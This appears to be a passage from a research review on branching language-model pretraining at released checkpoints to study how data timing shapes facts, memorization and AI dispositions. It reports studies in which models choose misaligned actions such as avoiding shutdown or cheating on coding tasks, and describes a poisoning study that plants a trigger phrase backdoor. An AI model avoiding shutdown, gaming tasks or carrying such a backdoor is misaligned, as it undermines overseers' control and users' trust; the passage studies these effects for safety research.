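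How early a model learns facts depends on which facts one counts. The early facts that Nadkarni and colleagues tracked in OLMo 2 1B are presumably among the easiest, because the model learned them all within 10,000 steps. Biderman and colleagues studied trivia questions and sums, and found a link between term frequency and accuracy in the larger Pythia models after step 65,000 (*f* = 0.45). For each checkpoint, they counted how often the relevant names or numbers had appeared in all the training text up to that point. Text from before step 65,000 may still matter for these tasks, because the counts include early mentions, which may have helped once the model became able to answer.

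### When a text has the most influence

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, estimated the influence of text at every stage of 18 Pythia runs. They define the influence of a batch as the amount by which its update brings the weights closer to those of the finished model:

influence = ‖*w*(final) − *w*(before)‖² − ‖*w*(final) − *w*(after)‖²

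In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, average influence peaked around step 40,000, or *f* = 0.28. Almost every sampled text moved the weights toward their final values until about step 70,000. Near the end of training, 8 to 10 percent of texts moved the weights away from those values. Literature was relatively more influential early in training, and science and computing text were relatively more influential later.

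Hostile-AI stories are literature, but I don't think the study shows that an early branch misses the period when they matter most. Its measure tracks movement in the weights, and Speck and Shepard's random characters moved the weights about as far as prose did. The estimates are also least accurate early in training, when their correlation with exact values is about 0.6, compared with 0.95 late in training. When Nishida and colleagues instead scored texts by their effect on prediction error in particular subjects, the shift from literature to science did not consistently appear. The low average influence before the peak is mildly encouraging for early branches, but it isn't evidence about any particular trait.

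Memorization gives a more direct measure. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) measured how much better Pythia models predicted a text after training on it, minus the improvement on text they had never been trained on. The immediate gain was larger early in training, when the learning rate was high. Much of it had faded by the end of the first pass through the data, when memorization was strongest for the most recent text. On this evidence, later training should largely erase memorization of the exact wording of stories in a short prefix.

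Biderman and colleagues had found that a text's position in the training order made almost no difference to whether the model memorized it. They counted a text as memorized only if the model could continue it word for word for 32 tokens, a much stricter standard than a small gain in probability. Lesci and colleagues think the different measures and statistics explain the disagreement. Neither study found that models remember early text better, and that is the finding that matters for a branch. But a story can leave a model with an expectation about AI even after the model has forgotten the wording, and neither study tested for that.

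### Whether longer training makes a model harder to change

Achille and colleagues found that their image networks lost the ability to reorganize after the early phase of training. Switching to sharp pictures after that point barely changed how strongly the output depended on each layer. The internal representations of Pythia models also change less and less after about step 10,000, though the falling learning rate may account for some of that.

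Behavior can still change after representations have settled. In the shorter of Biderman and colleagues' pronoun experiments, which altered only the last 7 percent of training, the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favoring gender stereotypes to going against them on one of two tests. A preference for male words appears within the first 1 percent of training, so a trait that forms early can still be reversible late. However, the experiment changed most of the masculine pronouns in the text, and changing a rarer kind of text might not have as large an effect.

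Longer pretraining can even make a model more sensitive to small changes in its weights. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned early, middle and final checkpoints of MultiBERT, an older language model, and slightly perturbed the weights during fine-tuning. On two of five tasks, the final checkpoint gave the largest barriers. Checkpoints of the original OLMo showed a similar pattern on math problems. These results count against the view that a network becomes steadily more stable as it trains. However, a model that is sensitive to small perturbations can still be hard to change in the particular way an experimenter wants.

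### Predictions for three branch points

The table gives predictions, not results, for how the branched effect would compare with the from-scratch effect. The predictions assume a Pythia-like run in which the experimenter removes the relevant text from the branch point to the end of training (*h* = 1).

| Branch point | Grammar | Facts | Dispositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (step 1,430; 3 billion tokens) | Too small for common rules, which the model has mostly learned | Close, except for very common facts | Close |
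| 10% (step 14,300; 30 billion tokens) | Mostly a test of forgetting | Somewhat too small, more so for common facts | Right direction, somewhat too small |
| 50% (step 71,500; 150 billion tokens) | Mostly a test of forgetting | Much too small for facts that recur often | Unpredictable in size |

The grammar predictions are the safest, because they rest on direct measurements in two model suites. Whether a model has learned a fact by the branch depends a lot on how often the text repeats it. A fact that appears ten times in the whole corpus will appear about once before a branch at 10 percent of training, and the model may well forget it, while a fact that appears a million times will have appeared about 100,000 times by then.

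The predictions for dispositions are much less certain. They assume that a disposition toward hostility depends on word meanings that are still changing 10 percent of the way through training, and that a small share of ordinary-looking fiction does not affect a model the way blurred pictures do. If hostility is instead a simple association between "AI" and a few menacing words, it could form by step 1,000, as the preference for male words does, and even a branch at 1 percent would start too late to prevent it. Later text in the branch would then have to gradually remove the association. The pronoun result suggests that a branch at 50 percent could have a large effect, but by then the model would already have trained on half the stories.

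Researchers have begun to test such predictions by inserting the same data at several checkpoints and by introducing safety data at different times. The most useful test would compare a 10 percent branch with a from-scratch run that uses the same filter. If the filter had less than half as much effect on hostility in the branch as in the from-scratch run, early training would be settling more than current evidence suggests.

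## Starting the same intervention at different released checkpoints

To test directly how much the branch point matters, researchers can insert the same text at several checkpoints of one training run and compare the results. Three studies have done this, one with invented facts, one with a hidden behavior and one with invented categories. The material was new to the models, so the checkpoints had no residual exposure to it.

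### Invented facts in OLMo

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They prepared fifteen test sentences for each passage. Five came straight from the passage, five paraphrased it, and five required combining facts from different parts of it. For each sentence, they measured ℓ, the log probability a model gave to the closing phrase.

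One study restarted the original OLMo models, the predecessors of OLMo 2, after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. These points are roughly *f* = 0.07, 0.2 and 0.6 for the 7B model, and 0.05, 0.16 and 0.5 for the 1B model. Over the next 1,000 steps, each model trained on forty passages once, another forty ten times in the same wording, and a third forty in ten different paraphrases. The repeats came 100 steps apart. Each model then trained for another 1,500 steps on ordinary text.

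The study uses two measures, which Chang and colleagues call effectivity and retainability. In plainer words they are gain and retention:

gain = ℓ(highest point in the 50 steps after an exposure) − ℓ(just before that exposure)

retention(*t*) = [ℓ(*t* steps after the last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)] / [ℓ(last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)]

The 50-step window accounts for Adam's running average of gradients, which keeps pushing the weights in a passage's direction for some time after the model has trained on it. Retention is 1 when ℓ is at its last peak and 0 when ℓ has fallen back to its value before the first exposure. If ℓ was −6.0 before the first exposure, −5.0 at the last peak and −5.4 some time later, retention at that point is 0.6.

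The 7B model gained more from each exposure than the 1B model did, but neither gained more at later checkpoints, even after training on nearly nine times as much text. This was true of all three kinds of test sentence.

The earliest 1B checkpoint's probabilities fluctuated so much that Chang and colleagues could fit a forgetting curve for only one of six combinations of test and repetition. The 7B model's probabilities were steady at about the same token count, and the researchers suggest that smaller models may need more pretraining before they can learn facts reliably. Experiments that branch a 1B model before *f* = 0.05 will probably need extra repeats.

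Chang and colleagues did not look at the very start of training. They also measured probabilities without checking what the models would write, and a passage can become much more probable and still never appear in a model's answers.

### A hidden behavior in Pythia

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied training text that plants a backdoor in a model. A model with a backdoor acts normally until a particular phrase appears in its prompt. Here, the phrase made the model switch from English to German.

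Souly and colleagues restarted the 6.9B Pythia model from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 (*f* = 0.24, 0.50 and 0.99) with the saved optimizer states, and trained each copy on ten batches of the harmful text. All three copies used the low learning rate that the original run had reached by step 142,000. The starting point made little difference, and every copy switched languages at a high rate after four batches. When they repeated the test at each checkpoint's original learning rate, the models needed about as many batches as before, but the results from step 35,000 were noisier.

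The outcome measure is a success rate, which can't go above 100 percent, so two models can look identical even if one has learned the behavior more firmly. The number of batches needed to reach 100 percent is more informative, though it is a coarse measure when only four are needed.

The same study includes 72 models trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Harmful text scattered throughout training taught these models to produce gibberish after the phrase. Success depended on how many harmful documents a model was trained on, and hardly at all on their share of its training text. The same was true of the resumed Pythia runs. Souly and colleagues note that resumed runs can help show whether resuming approximates training from scratch well, and this agreement is some evidence that it does.

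The evidence is only partial because the two sets of runs targeted different behaviors and used different models and scores. Subtracting one effect from the other therefore wouldn't show how far the resumed runs were off. Measuring that would take a from-scratch run with the language-switching text or a resumed run with the gibberish text. The existing runs show that one general rule holds in both settings, but they don't show that *E*(*f*, *h*) is close to *E*(0, *h*) for any particular change to the data.

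### Invented categories from the first step to the last

People who hear that robins have a certain kind of bone expect sparrows to have it too, but are less sure about whales. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models learn to generalize this way during pretraining. They made up eight creatures with nonsense names and arranged them in a family tree. The closest relatives shared six invented properties, more distant ones shared four, and the most distant shared two. The training text listed which creature had which property but never mentioned the categories.

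One creature also had an extra property, *P*, that the text never attributed to its closest relative. The six creatures outside this pair each had an extra property of their own, *C*₁ to *C*₆. The score is

advantage = log *p*(*P* | closest relative) − average of log *p*(*C*ᵢ | closest relative)

A model that has only memorized the sentences should score around zero, because memorization alone would not make it favor *P* for the relative. A positive score means the model extends a property more to close relatives than to distant ones.

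Sobotka and colleagues started from checkpoints throughout pretraining, from step 0 to step 143,000 for Pythia 160M and from step 0 to step 1.9 million for OLMo 2 1B. They trained each checkpoint for 5,000 steps on the original text with the invented facts mixed in. The advantage was larger at later checkpoints, with a few exceptions. They repeated each run three times with a fresh set of nonsense words, so the trend doesn't depend on one particular set.

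The model that starts at step 0 may generalize weakly only because it can't yet understand the sentences well. To save compute, Sobotka and colleagues used batches of 32 sequences instead of the 1,024 in Pythia's original run. Their 5,000 steps therefore cover about 330 million tokens, which the original run covered in 156 steps. A Pythia model with that little training is still learning basic grammar. The comparison among later checkpoints is more relevant to choosing a branch point.

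Another experiment more closely resembles a branch that replaces one kind of text with another. Sobotka and colleagues taught a model one family tree and then a second tree that regrouped the same creatures. The model learned the second tree less well than a copy that started from the same checkpoint and skipped the first tree. If stories about hostile AI and stories about trustworthy AI conflict in this way, a branch that swaps one for the other will understate the effect the swap would have in a model trained from scratch. However, the first tree appeared in every batch until the switch, which is much more exposure than a model would get from stories scattered through a short prefix.

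Larger models generalized less from the same invented facts, both in Pythia (70M to 2.8B) and in OLMo 2 (1B and 7B), whereas longer pretraining had the opposite effect. In Pythia, the larger models also memorized the facts faster. Each size kept the learning rate of its original run, so learning rate may explain part of the difference. Still, experiments on a small model might overestimate how far a trait spreads beyond the text used to teach it.

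### The learning rate changes along with the checkpoint

In most training runs the learning rate falls over time, so updates are usually smaller at later checkpoints. The 7B OLMo model had a learning rate of 0.00028 at the earliest of Chang and colleagues' three checkpoints and 0.0001 at the latest. If a text has less effect at the later checkpoint, the network may have become harder to change, or the updates may be smaller. Comparing branch points can't separate these explanations unless the experimenter also controls the learning rate.

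There are two options, and they answer different questions. Keeping each checkpoint's original rate shows what the text would have done at that point in the real run. Using one rate everywhere shows whether the network itself has become more or less receptive. The three studies made different choices:

| Runs | *f* | Learning rate | Effect of a later start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, main runs | 0.05 to 0.6 | original | no larger gain; slower forgetting of repeated passages in 7B |
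| Chang and colleagues, 7B rerun | 0.07 to 0.6 | average of the three original rates | no larger gain; no slower forgetting of passages |
| Souly and colleagues, main runs | 0.24 to 0.99 | lowest original rate | little difference |
| Souly and colleagues, rerun | 0.24 to 0.99 | original | little difference, but noisier at the earliest start |
| Sobotka and colleagues | 0 to about 1 | one fixed rate per model | stronger generalization |

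The rerun by Chang and colleagues shows that the choice of learning rate can reverse a result. In their main runs, retention of passages repeated word for word fell by 0.26 for every tenfold increase in steps at the earliest 7B checkpoint, and by 0.20 at the latest. With the same learning rate for all three checkpoints, the figures were 0.29 and 0.35, so the latest model forgot faster. It had seemed to retain the passages better in the main runs because the updates that followed them were small. The ability to combine facts from different parts of a passage was an exception, fading more slowly in the latest model than in the earliest at the common rate. The rerun also used batches one-sixteenth the usual size, so the learning rate was not the only change from the main runs.

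A single fixed rate isn't neutral either, because it suits some checkpoints better than others. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, took four checkpoints of the original OLMo 1B and trained them on biomedical abstracts mixed with passages from Chang and colleagues' collection. They scored the percentage improvement in log probability on the test sentences, and they tried three learning rates:

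| Fixed learning rate | *f* = 0.16 | *f* = 0.50 | *f* = 0.75 | *f* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 17.3 | 15.7 | 10.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.0004 | 25.2 | 24.8 | 21.4 | 18.8 |
| 0.0001 | 21.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 22.6 |

At the highest rate, the finished model learned less than a third as much as the earliest one. At the lowest rate, there was no decline. Kim and colleagues worked mainly with the middle rate and concluded that models lose some of their ability to learn as pretraining proceeds because they come to rely on a narrower set of internal components.

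The learning rate is a simpler explanation for at least part of the decline. According to Chang and colleagues, OLMo 1B was training at about 0.00038 when it reached the first of these checkpoints, so a rate of 0.0004 barely disturbed it. The rate had fallen much lower by the later checkpoints, so 0.0004 was a sudden increase, which can overwrite what a model already knows. The finished model's average score on six standard tests fell by 19.5 percent at 0.0004 but by 7.3 percent at 0.0001. Kim and colleagues also scored the models at the end of training, so their results combine how much a model gained with how much it had since forgotten.

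The result from Sobotka and colleagues suggests that a more mature network generalizes more readily. But they used only one learning rate per model, 0.0003 for Pythia and 0.0004 for OLMo 2, so it is an open question whether a late checkpoint would still generalize more readily at its own, lower rate.

A branched run that stands in for training from scratch should use the original learning-rate schedule, since the from-scratch run would follow it too. A fixed-rate comparison is worth adding when results differ between branch points and the experimenter wants to know why. It should use at least two rates. One sensible choice is the lowest original rate, which Souly and colleagues chose, because it doesn't raise the learning rate for any checkpoint.

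### What is left after the insertion ends

In all three studies, the effect of the inserted text faded once the models went back to ordinary text, though at very different speeds. In the 7B OLMo model, retention fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Chang and colleagues extended this line to estimate when retention would reach zero. For passages repeated word for word, they estimated about 100 billion tokens at the two earlier checkpoints and nearly 400 billion at the latest. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the measurements, which covered only about 6 billion tokens. If they are even roughly right, a fact that appears only early in a run of several trillion tokens will leave no trace by the end.

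Wording and batch size both affected how long a fact lasted. Repeating passages word for word produced larger gains than paraphrasing them, but those gains faded faster, and the two methods were about equal by step 2,000. When Chang and colleagues used batches one-sixteenth the size, the estimated point of complete forgetting dropped to between 3 and 9 billion tokens. In the experiment with invented family trees, both the memorized facts and the generalization decayed within a few hundred steps, possibly because those steps also used small batches.

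The backdoor lasted longer, weakening only slowly after Souly and colleagues gave the step-142,000 model five batches of harmful text and then trained it on clean text to the end of the original schedule. In another test, they inserted the backdoor at step 71,000 using three different mixtures of harmful and clean text. All three models switched languages almost every time at first, but the behavior then faded at different speeds. One model's rate fell faster than another's early on but was higher by step 3,000. A score taken right after insertion is evidently a poor guide to how well the behavior will last.

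Banaei and colleagues followed the effect of inserted documents through the whole of OLMo 2 1B's midtraining, about 24,000 steps in which the learning rate falls to zero. They compared documents that the model read near the beginning with documents it read near the end:

| When the model read the document | Peak effect (nats per token) | Share left at the end | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
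| before step 4,000 | 0.084 | 21% | about 0.018 |
| after step 20,000 | 0.022 | 82% | about 0.018 |

The early documents initially had nearly four times the effect of the late ones because the learning rate was high, but most of that effect faded over the long training that followed. The late documents' smaller effect lasted. Someone who looked only at the finished model would wrongly conclude that timing doesn't matter and that the model forgets nothing. Banaei and colleagues warn that the balance between initial effect and forgetting depends on this particular schedule. Their checkpoints were also 1,000 steps apart, so they missed the true peaks, and the effects probably faded more than they measured.

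By contrast, in *Hubble* (2025), a suite of models for studying memorization, models trained on the inserted passages only early in training did worse on memorization tests than those trained on them only late. In the runs that the project tracked over time, memorization rose while the passages were still appearing, peaked after the last one, and then declined.

An experimenter therefore has to decide when to score the branches. Scoring every branch the same number of steps after its insertion shows how receptive each checkpoint was. The three main studies did roughly this. Scoring every branch at the same *h*, ideally at the end of the run, shows what each insertion contributes to the finished model. The branch points could easily rank differently under the two methods.

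### Absorbing a text and generalizing from it

Chang et al. and Souly et al. found that the starting checkpoint made little difference, while Sobotka et al. found a clear trend. These findings may both hold if learning a particular item depends little on the stage of training, but applying it to something new depends on what the model has already learned. For example, to extend a property from one creature to its relative, a model has to detect which creatures are similar, and it may do this better after more training.

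Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, inserted the same passages into Pythia 160M and 2.8B at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000, and measured the longest stretch that each model could reproduce exactly. Later checkpoints reproduced longer stretches. This may be partly because a later checkpoint already predicts ordinary prose fairly well, so the same gain in probability can be enough to get a whole sentence right. That can't be the full explanation, because the trend also appeared when Huang and colleagues shuffled the words of the passages into nonsense.

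Their method also offers a substitute for missing optimizer states. They went back to an earlier checkpoint, trained forward to the branch point with a fresh optimizer, and used the running averages it had accumulated. This took about a million training sequences, or roughly 1,000 Pythia steps.

Another complication is that later checkpoints gained no more than earlier ones on Chang and colleagues' test sentences that required combining facts from different parts of a passage, which is a kind of generalization. The results may differ because everything needed for those sentences was in one passage, whereas the family tree was spread over many separate statements. Chang and colleagues' earliest checkpoint had already been trained on 170 billion tokens, more than half the number used in Pythia's entire training run. If the ability to generalize improves most before that point, their study would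 have missed that improvement.

A disposition is probably closer to the family tree than to a single fact. Hostile-AI stories can make a model hostile only if it generalizes from fictional characters to its own choices in situations that no story describes. If immature models are bad at this, stories in the first 1 or 2 percent of training should have relatively little effect, and later training has the most time to erase that effect. This is encouraging for an early branch that adds stories, because those early exposures are the ones it lacks. A short insertion near the end of training is more likely to mislead. The model generalizes best then, and testing it soon afterward leaves little time for forgetting, so the result could overstate the effect of spreading the same stories through the whole run.

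None of the three studies altered most of a model's training. Souly and colleagues' main comparison used ten of the 143,000 steps. Chang and colleagues inserted passages for less than 0.2 percent of the 7B run, and Sobotka and colleagues' insertion was equivalent to about 0.1 percent of Pythia's training. In an early branch, the altered text continues for nearly the whole run, so new exposures can make up for forgetting, and each document acts on a network that earlier altered documents have already changed. Under these conditions, a small difference between two starting points could grow or vanish. The three studies also only added material, so they can't show what happens when a branch withholds text the model has already begun to learn from.

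## Starting safety and alignment data at different times

A researcher can test whether a model has learned an invented fact by checking the probability it gives to the right ending. But the score for a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, depends on which situations the researcher chooses, how the model picks its words, and what training follows pretraining. Four studies have varied when a model starts training on text meant to make it safer or better behaved. Starting early helped in some comparisons and hurt in others, sometimes within the same study.

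### Switching partway through an ordinary run

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) is the oldest of the four and the most like a branched run. It trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, with the goal of avoiding offensive text, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. Its best method puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code, based on an automatic score. The model still learns from the bad text, but it writes the good kind when its prompt starts with the "good" marker.

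They used this method from the first step, and also from checkpoints of an ordinary run at *f* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.9, with the same batches in the same order. The models that switched later never caught up: the model trained with the markers throughout produced 1.3 pieces of personal information per 1,000 characters, compared with 1.8 for the switch at 0.5 and 2.3 for the switch at 0.9. It was also more resistant when another model wrote prompts to draw this information out. After ten rounds of attack, it was as bad as a model that switched late was after one. The gap was less clear for code style.

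The models that switched late trained on only a half or a tenth as much marked text, and Korbak and colleagues link the result to the amount of feedback. This makes it hard to tell whether timing itself matters, but it is less of a problem for judging a branched run, because a branch always misses the marked text from early training. The learning rate is a bigger worry, since Korbak and colleagues restarted the schedule at the switch and tuned it separately for each run.

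The five methods tested included plain filtering, which drops the worst documents. Starting the filter at *f* = 0.5 is the nearest published equivalent to starting to withhold hostile-AI stories partway through training. Filtering was always one of the two best methods, and starting early tended to matter more for the methods that worked better overall.

### Safety data after 0, 20 or 60 percent of training

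In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found cases where a later start was better. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and prepared three kinds of safety data. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the danger, turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and scattered a special warning marker through harmful text. One model got this data from the start, one after 20 percent of training and one after 60 percent. A fourth trained only on safe text throughout.

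They generated answers in two ways. Ordinary sampling picks each token at random from the ten most likely, while SafeBeam generates ten continuations in parallel and discards the half most likely to produce the warning marker next. The table shows which start time gave the safest model.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
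| After further training on math problems | about 20% | 0% |
| Under attack with optimized strings of characters | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four under ordinary sampling. Earlier work had suggested that a model with no exposure to harmful content understands it poorly and is more likely to comply with harmful requests.

The models' safety ranking depended on which of the two methods was used to generate the answers, although the weights were the same. Starting the safety data later therefore did not simply weaken its effect, since that would have changed safety steadily and in the same direction under both methods. A researcher who scored the models with only one method would have inferred the wrong general rule.

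Sam and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell safe text from harmful text using the activity in each model's final layer. It worked best on the model that had safety data from the start, especially when that data included the warning marker. However, that model was not the safest under ordinary sampling, so the classifier's accuracy is a poor substitute for testing behavior. Tests should also check whether models refuse harmless requests. Under ordinary sampling, models that started safety data 0 or 20 percent of the way through training complied with slightly more harmless requests.

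Two features of the design limit what it can show about branches. The first is that models that started on safety data earlier also got more of it. The model that started at 20 percent had 480 billion tokens of training left, and the one that started at 60 percent had 240 billion. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data did not consistently give a safer model, and conclude that timing matters as well as quantity. But a moderate dose might work better than a large one, whenever it starts. Testing this would require training a model on the smaller dose, spread evenly from the first step.

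The second difference is the text that came before the safety data. The late-starting runs first trained on safe-only text, whereas a Pythia or OLMo checkpoint has already trained on ordinary web pages, including harmful ones. The advantage of starting at 20 percent could come from that safe-only first phase, which a branch from a released checkpoint can't reproduce.

### Text about AI, added throughout or only late

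Tice and colleagues started from an ordinary training run. Their test has 4,174 scenarios in which an AI can choose an aligned action or a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. For each of 2,671 scenarios, they had other models write thousands of documents about AIs facing similar choices. They had none written for the other 1,503, which were based on a textbook, to see whether any effect would spread to them.

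The ordinary 6.9-billion-parameter model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. When documents about well-behaved AIs made up about 1 percent of its training text, the rate fell to 9 percent. On the textbook scenarios, it fell from 40 to 6 percent. Filtering out text about AI reduced the two rates less, to 31 and 22 percent.

Two variants received the documents late. One trained on them only during midtraining (*f* = 0.91), and the other only during continued pretraining (*f* = 1). Each got about 500 million tokens of them, compared with 5.5 billion for the model that had them throughout. The share of the full effect that a late start recovers is

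recovery = (rate with late text − ordinary rate) / (rate with text throughout − ordinary rate)

The table gives the misalignment rates on the first set of scenarios. For the aligned text, recovery is in brackets. The post-trained models received instructions only on how to answer.

| Text added | When | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| aligned AI | throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
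| aligned AI | midtraining | 6.0% (109%) | 24.2% (49%) |
| aligned AI | continued pretraining | 0.9% (123%) | 15.2% (91%) |
| misaligned AI | throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| misaligned AI | midtraining | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| misaligned AI | continued pretraining | 73.5% | 45.7% |

In the base models, adding text late had more effect than spreading it throughout training, even though the late dose was less than a tenth as large. Recency can't explain the midtraining result, because the model that had the text throughout also trained on the same 500 million tokens during midtraining. The only planned difference was the 5 billion tokens it had trained on before that, which seem to have made the later text less effective. With misaligned text, the gap between the two models was 16 points. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and their error bars cover changes in prompt wording, so chance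 could account for some of the gap.

This comparison is the relevant one for a branch, because the two models differ only in whether the altered text started early. A run branched at *f* = 0.91 would have overstated the effect on the base model. After post-training, it would have understated the effect, showing only half the benefit of the aligned text. That share depends on the prompt. The midtraining variant recovered 81 percent of the benefit when the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

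The branch would have wrongly suggested that including misaligned text, which depicts hostile AI, throughout training makes this model a worse chat assistant. After post-training, the model that had this text throughout was 8 points less misaligned than the ordinary model, while the midtraining variant was 10 points more misaligned. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with long exposure to bad behavior may be easier for post-training to correct.

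The continued-pretraining result needs extra caution because part of the difference may not come from the documents. That variant was trained on an extra billion tokens, half of them repeated from midtraining, with a learning rate that climbed back to the midtraining peak. The ordinary model it is compared with did not get this extra training.

The filtered model is closest to the hostile-AI example, and its advantage shrank from 14 points to 4 after post-training. Filtering and adding misaligned text therefore both lowered the final rate, so the effect of removing a kind of text can't be inferred from an experiment that adds more of it. Tice and colleagues did not test a filter that starts late.

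### Early and late starts with the same dose

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) compared starting early and starting late with the same amount of data. They had a model write short comments on about 10 percent of their training documents, in the voice of an assistant that judges each text by a written set of principles, which they call a constitution. The comments average 53 tokens, and a special marker introduces each one. One model trained on the comments from the first step. Another trained normally until midtraining, then trained on all the comments at once. This second model saw the documents again as context for the comments but wasn't trained on them again, so both models learned from the same tokens.

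After identical post-training, the results for the 3-billion-parameter models depended on the test:

- On questions about the constitution, the early start clearly helped and the late start did very little.
- On moral dilemmas that the training text never targeted, the early model chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. The late model was no better than the ordinary one.
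- On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, the late start did as well as the early one or better.

A late branch would thus have reproduced all of the effect on jailbreaks but none of the effect on the dilemmas. Minder and colleagues think that recent exposure to the comments may strengthen the refusals that post-training teaches. Their models that saw the comments early and again in midtraining did well on all three kinds of test.

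A smaller experiment would have missed most of this. The early model's lead over the late one on the dilemmas was only about 4 points with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, compared with 19 points with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. It isn't clear whether the extra parameters or the extra text made the difference. A branch of a 1-billion-parameter model might therefore agree well with training from scratch simply because neither shows much effect at that size.

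These results are hard to reconcile with those of Tice and colleagues, who found that late text worked well. The type of text may partly explain the difference. Tice and colleagues' documents describe AIs in situations much like the test scenarios, while the comments are brief reactions to ordinary web pages. In a separate experiment, Tice and colleagues added fiction about kind and steadfast AIs during midtraining, and it had much less effect than the scenario documents. Perhaps late text is enough to teach a model what to do in familiar situations but not to give it values it can apply elsewhere. The weak late result on the constitution questions doesn't fit that explanation well, though, because those questions are close to what the comments teach.

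### How far late text generalizes

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the scenario documents on a stronger model, similar in size to its o4-mini reasoning model. After ordinary pretraining, one copy trained on 340 million tokens about aligned AIs, another on the same amount about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither. All three then trained on math, coding and reasoning, but not on safety, because safety training could have hidden the effect.

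On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. In chat tests on matters such as deception and harmful advice, the copy trained on aligned text and the copy trained on misaligned text scored about the same on all but two tests, and on one of those two the copy trained on misaligned text behaved better. Both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. In tasks where the models acted on their own, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

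One possible explanation is that both sets of documents made alignment more salient to the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. Without the misaligned copy, the improvement in chat would have seemed to come from the good examples. An experiment that only adds a branch with stories about trustworthy AI has the same weakness. A third run with stories about untrustworthy AI would help show whether the AIs' behavior in the stories matters.

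OpenAI didn't train a model with the documents from the start, so the study can't show whether the late start caused the weak generalization. The researchers suggest trying to insert the documents earlier, and say that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

### What to measure in a branched run

A branch meant to test a disposition needs at least one test that closely resembles the altered text and one that differs greatly from it. If an effect appears only in the similar test, the model may have learned little more than what AIs do in a particular kind of story. Jailbreak resistance should be scored separately from values because the two responded differently to timing. Averaging them would have hidden the main finding of Minder and colleagues.

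Base models also need a test format they can handle. Tice and colleagues included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining to familiarize their models with the format, then averaged results over eight versions of each prompt, with the answers in both orders. The released Pythia models had no such preparation, which is another reason to test them by comparing the probabilities of endings. Minder and colleagues also compared probabilities, because their models often hedged or refused in free-form responses.

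Researchers should then apply the same post-training to the intervened run and the control, and repeat the tests. Tice and colleagues found that post-training can shrink or reverse an effect, but it can also reveal one. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, the advantage of early comments on the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training conversations matched the comments' style. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on the documents they trained on beforehand. Such documents shape how a model responds to later training, and testing only the base model can easily miss this.

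A small change in post-training data can greatly change a model's behavior. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning ships' crews fairly. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When they replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favored profit, that rate fell to 13 percent.

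Both versions still endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, so asking a branched model about its values can't replace testing what it chooses. In a smaller model, Baines and colleagues replaced the supervised examples with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful answers. The charter text then raised charter-following by only 8 points over a control, compared with 34 points under supervised fine-tuning, so a branched result after one kind of post-training may not hold after another.

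A third round of tests, run after further training on something unrelated, measures how durable the disposition is, and the results differ. Tice and colleagues' post-trained models kept roughly the same misalignment rates through 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Minder and colleagues trained theirs on chemistry, which weakened the values of all the models, though those that had started early stayed ahead. The success rate of plain harmful requests rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent, and mixing in a little safety data brought it back down.

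These extra rounds take much less compute than the branch itself. Sam and colleagues used about 16 GPU-hours for a round of fine-tuning and roughly 5,000 for each pretraining run.

### Why a branched effect is not a lower bound

A branched experiment can underestimate or overestimate the effect of training on more of the altered text, so its result is not a safe minimum. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which added documents about compassion to a finished Llama model, suggests that its own effects might have been larger with more of those documents. It also notes that text may have more influence when a model learns it last, which would make the measured effects too large. The four timing studies include both underestimates and overestimates, and for Tice and colleagues' misaligned text, the branched effect had the wrong sign.

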